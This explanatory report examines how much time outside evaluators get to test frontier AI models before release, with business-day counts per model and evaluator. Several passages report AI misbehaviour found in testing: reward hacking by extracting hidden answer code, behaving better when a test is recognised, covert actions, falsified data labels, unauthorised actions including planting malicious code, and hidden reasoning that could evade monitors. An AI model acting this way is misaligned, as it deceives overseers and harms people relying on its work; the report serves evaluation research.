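# Giving outside safety evaluators enough time before AI models are released

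## Who tests AI models before release, and the dates that matter

Before a company releases a powerful new AI model to the public, external evaluators often test it for dangerous abilities. These evaluators may be government institutes or independent organisations. The practice is recent. An outside team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Britain set up a government institute to do such testing later that year. There is still no common timetable, and an evaluator may have a model for several weeks or for a few days. The time available limits which tests it can run, and so how much anyone can conclude from the statement that outsiders tested a model before launch.

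### What the tests look for

Most of the work concerns large-scale harm. The British government's AI Security Institute set out its priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. It put misuse first, testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems. It also tests autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that might limit human oversight, and attacks the safeguards that keep users away from a model's dangerous abilities. Other evaluators concentrate on whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them, for instance by doing badly on purpose when they detect a test.

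In a cybersecurity test, the evaluator may hide a piece of text (a "flag") in a computer system and let the model try to reach it. In a biology test, the evaluator may compare how well people do a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and with an internet search alone. Testing what a model can do requires different access from testing what its safeguards let an ordinary user obtain. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. This keeps refusals from hiding what a model can do.

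Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Elicitation means prompting, equipping or adapting a model so that a test shows what it can do. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Elicitation takes time, so a hurried test is more likely to miss a danger than to report one that does not exist. The institute's automated tests took a few days, while those that needed human experts took up to several weeks.

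### What outsiders add

Developers test their own models and know them better than outsiders do, but they still accept part of the case for outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes three uses for these checks. Outsiders can check the company's work, for example by re-running a test in which the model scored just below a danger threshold. They can assess the same risk with their own methods and see whether they reach the same conclusion. They can also contribute knowledge the company lacks, particularly in highly specialised or classified fields. The forum sees outside checks as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement for it.

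In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the results of this practice in other industries. They add that published information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. An external evaluator with its own access can sometimes supply this information.

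The AI Security Institute thought the science was too immature for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A test before release can find a problem in time for the developer to fix it, but a clean result means only that those testers, with the access and time they had, did not find one.

### The main evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government's testing body. It examines the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse. As part of the state, it can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack.

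Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Commerce Department later renamed it CAISI and, as the science-policy group SSTI reported, adjusted its priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in the government. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". According to NIST's *Center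 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* page, the centre's current remit includes unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Three independent organisations also test models before release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much a model can do without human help, mostly using software and research tasks. It rates the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for deception, especially "scheming", in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works on biological risk and compares models with trained scientists on practical laboratory problems.

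These bodies are small for the job. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and had no permanent leader in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Frontier Model Forum also says few independent organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Developers can also release models on the same day. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator testing all three would have had to split its staff among them, so a testing period that seemed long enough for one model would have been too short for each.

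### Access by invitation

Almost all of this testing is voluntary, so the developer chooses when it starts and on what terms. The developer also chooses the checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which may differ from the version the public eventually gets. Brundage and colleagues describe a system of one-off contracts, rarely public, under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Several of these researchers work for METR or Apollo Research and would gain from better terms, but the developers' own description is similar. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, writes that companies engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and in practice the company judges which times those are.

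The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues more strongly that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies select. This slightly overstates the problem, since companies don't select UK AISI or CAISI as they would a supplier. But a government institute without legal power to demand a model must still wait for the company to invite it to test one.

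An outside evaluator can lose access to a model before release for reasons unrelated to testing. UK AISI has typically tested models before their release. In September 2026, however, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Reuters relayed a report that the administration had dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither change appears to have required anything more formal than a request, and an evaluator planning a test for late September would have had no way to insist on its dates.

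More outsiders may soon test AI models. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Hiring an auditor does not by itself determine how long before a launch the auditor gets access to the model.

### Six dates

Phrases such as "two weeks of pre-release access" are hard to assess because they can refer to several different periods. Specifying six dates makes them precise. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented example, set in a month that begins on a Monday and has no public holidays.

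| Date | What happens | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | The evaluator learns that a model is coming and when the developer plans to launch it | Monday 1st |
| First working access | The evaluator's staff can actually run their tests on the model | Thursday 4th, morning |
| Final checkpoint fixed | The developer stops changing the version it will release | Tuesday 9th, morning |
| Findings due | The evaluator's results must reach the developer | Thursday 11th, evening |
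| First outside user | Someone other than the developer and its evaluators starts to use the model | Friday 12th |
| General release | Any customer can use the model | Monday 15th |

The evaluator in this case has six business days, from Thursday the 4th to Thursday the 11th, to test the model and write up the results. The developer could still say that it gave a two-week window, because 14 days separate the first message from the launch. Four of those days fall on weekends, and three more pass while lawyers finish the contract and engineers find out why requests from the evaluator's account keep failing. The last business day before the launch comes after the deadline for results.

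Only three of the six fall after the developer has fixed the final checkpoint. Results from the first three are for an earlier version that nobody outside the developer will use, and they apply to the released model only if the last changes were minor. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that replicating results may require a nearly identical version of the model. The evaluator can repeat its most important tests on the final version, but must then leave others undone.

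The developer also needs time to act on the evaluator's findings. If the evaluator reports on Thursday evening that it has found a way around the safeguards against biological misuse, and customers get access on Friday morning, the developer has no business day in which to fix the fault and have the fix checked. It can only postpone the launch or release the model with a fault it knows about.

Two terms distinguish these stretches of time. The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first working access and the date its findings are due. In the invented case, it is six business days. The notice period runs from when evaluators are told about a model, or given access to it, until its release. Its length depends on which end points are used. In the same case, it is 14 calendar days from the first message to general release, but eight from working access to the first outside user.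 A promise of notice that doesn't specify the end points therefore guarantees less than its number of days suggests.

The order in the table is the usual one, but nothing enforces it. A developer may keep adjusting a model after the findings are due, in which case no evaluator has tested the version that is released. How the developer launches the model can also change the dates. In a quiet release, the developer makes a model available without announcing it as a new model or publishing its safety tests at the time. A surprise release gives external evaluators little or no warning. In a stealth preview, the developer offers an unreleased model to the public under a false or anonymous name, so outside use may begin long before the official launch. A staggered release opens the model to selected users first and to everyone later, which can give evaluators extra days before general release,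 but not before the first outside use.

### The system card

People reconstructing these dates for a real model usually start with its system card, also called a model card, where the developer reports the model's tests and safeguards. The developer may also name the external evaluators, summarise their findings, and say how long they had access and which checkpoint they used.

The card matters so much because most of the other records are closed. The contracts are private. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reported. The centre still releases some guidance. In late November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the improvement in what people can do when AI helps them. But the draft covers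 method, not how long anyone spent with a given model. The White House's voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models had been complete since August but was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

The main public evidence of how much time an evaluator had comes from the developer that decided how much to give. A developer can write "two weeks" in a system card and mean the notice period, the testing window or the length of the contract, or it can leave the number out. The card may also omit an evaluator whose results arrive after it is published, so a missing name is weak evidence that no test took place.

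## Estimating how much time an evaluation needs

The evaluator in the invented case above had six business days, probably enough to run one set of automated tests and write up the results. Whether it could do more would depend mainly on how much it had prepared beforehand and how many requests the developer let it send at once.

The table lists the usual steps of an evaluation, with the earliest point at which each can start.

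| Step | Earliest start | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and security | Months before access | People |
| Writing tests and a draft report | Months before access | People, with software |
| Discussion with the developer | Before access, then throughout | People |
| Connecting to the model | First access | People, with software |
| Trial runs and repairs | First access, after rehearsal on a public model | People, with software |
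| Elicitation | After the first trial runs | People, with software |
| Expert red-teaming | First access | People |
| Full runs and repeats | After elicitation | Software |
| Reading transcripts | As soon as runs finish | Software first, then people |
| Final write-up | When the main results are in | People |

Evaluators mostly have to work in order: connecting to the model, fixing problems with the setup, eliciting the model's abilities, running the tests and reading the results. A delay in one step therefore delays the rest. Red-teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, can happen at the same time as these steps.

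### Before the model arrives

The first delays come from agreeing on what the evaluator may see and publish, and from making sure the evaluator can keep an unreleased model secret. The AI Security Institute sorts its staff into groups, each with a named list and access only to what its work requires, and uses code names for each main AI company and each pre-release test. The developer and evaluator don't need the model to make these arrangements, so they can settle them months ahead and keep them for later models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests following a shared standard, which leaves fewer terms to negotiate, and having the developer appoint one person to coordinate the work.

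Most of the test-writing can happen early too. Before it connects to a model, the AI Security Institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report, including the kind of headline statements it expects to make. It also runs its automated tests regularly on public models to get scores for comparison. The final prompts and settings have to wait because they depend on the new model.

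An evaluator that discovers on the second day of an evaluation that its tests are too easy is unlikely to replace them by the sixth. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that a client of EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

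### Getting the tests to work

Once the evaluator has access, its software may not fit the developer's interface. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, through an interface that had no setting for requesting several answers at once. METR's software therefore used more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each action, so METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far. For a later model, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide written for outside assessors. Such a guide takes a developer little work and saves the evaluator some guesswork.

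Trial runs expose faults in the tests. When METR examined 152 failed runs by GPT-4o in 2024, it attributed 68 to real limits of the model and 78 to mistakes that seemed easy to fix. Simply counting failures would have made the model look weaker than it was.

Faulty tasks can have a similar effect. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven tasks that had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools the model did not have. METR warned that this correction was biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

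The next step, elicitation, is the hardest to schedule. The evaluator changes prompts and may also improve the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and, if the developer allows it, train the model further. The evaluator has to tune these on different tasks from those it will score, or it may overstate the model's ability.

Changes to the test setup can raise scores substantially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports one automated test in which an experimental scaffold more than doubled the result of the standard one. Evaluators can't know in advance whether the next change will bring such a gain. It is sensible to stop once several changes in a row have failed to raise the score, but the deadline may come first.

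### Calculating the run time

The time for the full runs is easier to estimate. Suppose an evaluator has a model attempt each of 100 tasks six times, and each attempt takes four hours. The attempts take 2,400 hours in total. If the developer lets the evaluator run 20 attempts at once, one pass takes 120 hours, or five days.

| Plan | Attempts | Running at once | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 600 | 20 | 5 |
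| One pass and one full repeat | 1,200 | 20 | 10 |
| One pass at half the rate limit | 600 | 10 | 10 |
| One pass and one repeat at half the limit | 1,200 | 10 | 20 |
| One pass at five times the limit | 600 | 100 | 1 |

These are calendar days, assuming the machines run through nights and weekends and nothing breaks. The evaluator in the earlier case had about seven and a half such days, from its first access on a Thursday morning to its deadline the following Thursday evening. That was enough time for one pass but not a repeat. After the developer settled on the final checkpoint on the Tuesday, the evaluator had time for only about half a pass on the version that the public would get.

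In this example, rerunning seven repaired tasks would take 42 attempts and 12 hours. A new checkpoint or a better scaffold affects every task and adds another five days, so it is better to finish elicitation on a small sample before starting the full runs.

Evaluators run each task several times because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. For one public test of command-line work, Anthropic ran 89 tasks 15 times each, for a total of 1,335 runs. It split the runs into three batches at different times to reduce the effect of conditions on any one occasion.

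The developer largely decides how many attempts can run at once. According to Axios, researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reach its cap. If two evaluators split the capacity in the example equally, each can run ten attempts at once and needs ten days for a pass, even though their access period is no shorter. A developer that cannot move its launch date can still let evaluators run more tests by raising the limit.

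If the agreement limits tokens, the evaluator can calculate how many to request before signing. At METR's ceiling of 32 million tokens per attempt, the 600 attempts could use up to 19.2 billion tokens. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. For a similar model, a 5 million token ceiling would reduce the maximum to 3 billion with little loss in performance.

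### The work that still needs people

After the test runs finish, someone has to check how the model got its scores. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

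Software can do the first reading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs, and people then re-scored the clear cases. Whether to count the cheats as successes mattered much less there, since doing so raised the estimate only to 3 hours 50 minutes. The time needed for reading therefore depends on how the model behaves, which the evaluator cannot know when it agrees to a deadline.

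Automated checks also miss things. Anthropic corrected some of its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in the weeks after release, when a better detector found cheating that the first one had missed. On one web-research test, the new detector found 11 more suspect answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those problems, and the model still got eight of the 11 right. Although Anthropic had unlimited access to its own model, it had not finished checking by launch day.

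Time pressure can also lead testers to rely on the model they are testing. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own evaluation, though it found no sign of this. An external evaluator can reduce the risk by using a different model, but its staff must still understand the changes they accept from that model.

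Red-teaming and studies with human participants are harder to speed up. The AI Security Institute usually has its red-teamers test each scenario only once because of the effort involved. The human-participant studies, which measure how much a model helps people, take so long that the institute cannot run them for every danger.

Talking to the developer can save time. The AI Security Institute asks for regular technical discussions before and during a test, and for the developer's own results so it can check its work against them. METR went further with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and relied on assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI said, among other things, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR might have needed weeks to look for such techniques itself. But it did not verify the assurances,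 which made its result somewhat less independent.

Writing up results takes longer than many schedules allow. The AI Security Institute needs one to two weeks for even its lightest automated tests, including quality checks and reporting. A public report may take even longer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff, for example, had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. An evaluator can avoid using testing time for that review by sending its findings to the developer first and preparing the public text later.

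### What fits into three weeks

Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, an evaluator can use basic prompting, existing tools and public tests to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of a model's abilities. It usually lacks time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed. With 20 business days or more, it can do these things and repeat its tests often enough to get more reliable statistics. They assume the same number of staff in each case, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work.

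The AI Security Institute is more optimistic. Its middle tier of testing takes one to two weeks and includes elicitation tailored to the model, new ways of attacking the model's safeguards and some expert red-teaming. Preparation may explain part of the difference, since the institute has its tests written and approved before it gets the model. It also calls its tiers an "ideal end state", which suggests that real tests do not always keep to them.

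The institute moves to a slower tier when a faster one produces a worrying or surprising result. After the one or two weeks of the middle tier, full red-teaming and human studies can take several more weeks. If the tiers run one after another, they can take longer than 20 business days in total. A window long enough for a harmless model may therefore be too short for a dangerous one. Skipping the later tiers after a clean first result is also risky, because the institute does not yet know how often its quick tests miss something that slower ones would find.

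A short test can still be useful when a model differs little from its predecessor. METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and miclchen spot-checked. METR had an established set of tasks and earlier results for comparison, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. Even so, it could not complete a like-for-like comparison of different scaffolds.

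Charnock and colleagues argue that extra information about a model loses value when evaluators have no time to study it, and that each further form of access usually takes time to use. One exception is access to log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. These are useful even in a short window because they let an evaluator get equally precise results from fewer runs. Experimental methods that examine or alter the model's internal workings probably need more than 20 business days.

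None of these estimates comes from measuring how many more problems evaluators find with each extra day. Charnock and colleagues drew on published literature, company reports and discussions with experts. Their figure of 20 business days is the one in the EU's code of practice, so it does not independently support the code. The institute drew on its own experience. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to give comparable teams the same model for different lengths of time and compare what they found. Without such a study, the best evidence comes from tests in which the evaluators reported what they could not do.

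### METR and o1-preview

One such test took place in 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI (2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and a later version of o1-preview on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. Excluding a public holiday, METR had ten business days with the first version and five with the last.

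With a basic scaffold, the o1 models did badly at multi-step tasks. They wrote good plans and short pieces of code, but struggled to use tools and to respond when something went wrong. METR then built a scaffold in which the o1 models advised other models. The resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time, did with METR's standard scaffold. On seven difficult AI research tasks, o1-preview made real progress on two. This was somewhat worse than the best public model, but METR could not compare them precisely because of connection speed problems.

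METR said that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the new models' abilities, although their scores alone suggested that they were no more capable than existing models. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR believed that only a small proportion of them reflected fundamental limits of the model. This suggests that further work on the scaffold would have raised the scores, but it doesn't show how much more time METR needed.

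The model was also changing. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school-level problems, and the final version solved 43.0%. An evaluator that spent all its time testing the near-final version would have missed that improvement.

### When the model recognises the test

More time with the same tests would not have been enough for Apollo Research in January 2026. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, but according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

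In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, meaning behaviour seriously at odds with what the developer intends, and the model often said that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo asked readers not to take its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

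UK AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days and did report results. It found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. But when UK AISI showed the model a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. The model's not mentioning a test was therefore weak evidence that it hadn't noticed one. UK AISI warned that this complicated its findings and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

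The two evaluators used different tests, which may explain why Apollo saw frequent mentions and UK AISI saw few. They also responded differently to similar doubts. Anthropic learned more from UK AISI's narrow result, with its warnings, than it would have from no result. Apollo's refusal made it harder for anyone to mistake a brief check for a finding that the model was safe.

Such doubts matter because a model may behave better when it believes it is in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed statements about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such statements lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

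To run this check, an evaluator needs permission to edit the model's reasoning and time for more runs. In the illustrative example above, one pass with the reasoning untouched and another with the thoughts about testing removed would take ten days. A third pass, with such thoughts inserted, would bring the total to 15. People would also have to check that the edits had changed nothing else. Even these runs would not reveal when the model recognizes a test without saying so. Apollo Research reports that researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model expressed it.

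Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from the deeper access it recommends. Anthropic's experiments suggest a smaller effect, at least for Claude Opus 4.6. After suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, Anthropic concluded that a much less test-aware version would behave only slightly worse. But it reached that conclusion with tools that external evaluators often lack. Evaluators can prepare more realistic scenarios before a model arrives, but they can't find out whether the model recognizes them as tests until they have access to it.

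## Finding out how much time evaluators got

Testers have complained in the press at least twice that they get less time than they used to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarizes the report. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and some of that model's worrying abilities were discovered only after two months. It allowed less than a week for o3, a reasoning model then close to launch. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

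TechBriefly attributed the rush to competition, particularly from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", but didn't dispute that the schedule had become shorter.

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the voluntary arrangement, in which evaluators depend on companies and "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that complains publicly may not be invited back, which could explain why the most direct criticism came from someone who had left METR.

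Neither story gives the number of days a named evaluator had with a named model. Finding that out requires going through system cards and the evaluators' own reports.

### The reported windows

Most entries in the table up to April 2026 come from miclchen's list; miclchen advises anyone who needs verified information to check the original documents. The later entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from Anthropic and METR (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, from METR (2026) on Mythos 5.2, and from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

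The business-day counts run from first access to the end of testing, or to the last business day before release if no end date is known. A dash means the reported facts aren't enough to work out a count.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported access or testing | Business days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from August 2022; six months, according to testers | About 125 | miclchen; TechBriefly |
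| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 26 August to 9 September | 10 | OpenAI in 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | About 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | At most 5 | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July; first results 1 August | 20 to release, 17 to first results | miclchen |
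| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | At most 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 8 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | About 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | miclchen |
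| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | About 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January, no end date | At most 8 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | Anthropic; METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | No access before release | 0 | Ticong |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | At most 3 | OpenAI |
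| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | "Limited" time, no dates | — | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | METR | Observations dated 23 September | — | METR |

The table doesn't list every outside test, so a model missing from it may still have been tested, and its developer may have disclosed the dates.

### Converting reports into business days

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the simplest case. UK AISI received an early snapshot on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. UK AISI therefore had "seven days before launch", but only five business days for both testing and reporting. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

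METR received GPT-5 on Thursday 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch on Thursday 7 August. That is 20 business days, counting 10 July but not launch day. METR shared its preliminary results on Friday 1 August, after 17 business days, and described the evaluation as three weeks of work, which would normally mean 15. The same test could therefore be reported as 20, 17 or 15 business days. The 17 days are the closest to the time METR had for testing, and the remaining three were the time OpenAI had to respond to the first results before launch.

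Round numbers can make an evaluation period look longer than it was. METR gave its time on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as two weeks, but the reported dates run from a Tuesday to the Friday of the following week. That is eight business days, excluding the American public holiday Veterans Day.

It can also be unclear whether "days" includes weekends. UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 began on Thursday 13 November 2025. There were only seven business days from then until the release on Monday 24 November, so the eight days must include at least one weekend day. If they were consecutive calendar days, six were business days.

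The same ambiguity might explain the two figures for o3. OpenAI's 15 days match METR's three weeks if OpenAI counted only weekdays, but are almost a week short if it counted weekends too. Either way, METR had longer than the "under a week" reported by the Financial Times. Both accounts can be true, since the newspaper's sources may have worked for other testers or had access only to a later version.

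The entry for o1-preview shows why the originals are worth checking. The list by miclchen leaves out the first version METR received. Omitting it would halve the total to five business days.

### The releases of autumn 2026

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access, with the model's reasoning visible. But its assessment rested mainly on evidence from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and let METR interview a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own, on open-ended research, training a small language model faster and conceptual arguments. It could not have run 212 benchmarks itself in ten days and still done much else, but using Anthropic's scores made it more reliant on the company's figures.

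UK AISI had no time with the same model before release. Ticong, citing another Financial Times report, writes that Anthropic declined to let the institute test it, although the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. In those earlier cybersecurity tests, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the tests did not reflect ordinary use.

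Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment. Ticong does not establish whether the incident was related to the later refusal. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute that had recorded the original behaviour could not check that improvement before launch.

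OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, yet Apollo Research had only three days to test it for deception and sabotage. For two of those days, Apollo had high-throughput access, which let it send many requests at once and run one scenario 30,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of the 10,000 runs that had no added warning about the harm false data would cause. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs.

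Running more tests in the same time did not solve the problem of models recognising them. Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Thirty thousand runs are enough to measure precisely how often a rare behaviour occurs, but only in the scenario tested.

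UK AISI examined abilities that could help Astra escape monitoring, and attributed the limited depth of its analysis partly to the limited testing time. It found that Astra could do more reasoning than earlier models without writing it down, and had more control over what it did write. However, the institute could not complete its agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out a task in several steps, and it did not directly test whether Astra succeeds in evading monitors. OpenAI gives no access dates for UK AISI, or for SecureBio and the security company Irregular, which also tested the model.

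METR dates its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the model launched on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic had far more time to act on the findings than OpenAI had with GPT-5, but METR tested an early snapshot rather than the released version.

### Developers that report less

Nearly all the detailed entries concern Anthropic and OpenAI. For other companies, the best comparison is a late 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. The review drew partly on a survey that asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any external evaluator before release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks and at most three for GPT-5, Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five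 weeks for Grok 4.

On those figures, OpenAI gave evaluators the least time of the three companies. But Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so an outsider cannot ask them whether the figures are right. METR published its own dates for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Since the survey asked for the maximum time, other evaluators of the same models may have had much less.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, said it had worked with a state-affiliated research academy on GLM-4.6 but did not say for how long. These are all 2025 models, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

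### Whether windows are shrinking

The record supports a large fall in evaluators' time with models since 2023. Outside experts reportedly had six months with GPT-4, and in 2024 OpenAI's red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch, which miclchen inferred from the reported dates. No dated entry since then is nearly as long. The comparison exaggerates the fall, though, because those early programmes gave many individual experts access to a series of changing versions, while METR's later tests were concentrated projects by one organisation, with tasks it had already prepared.

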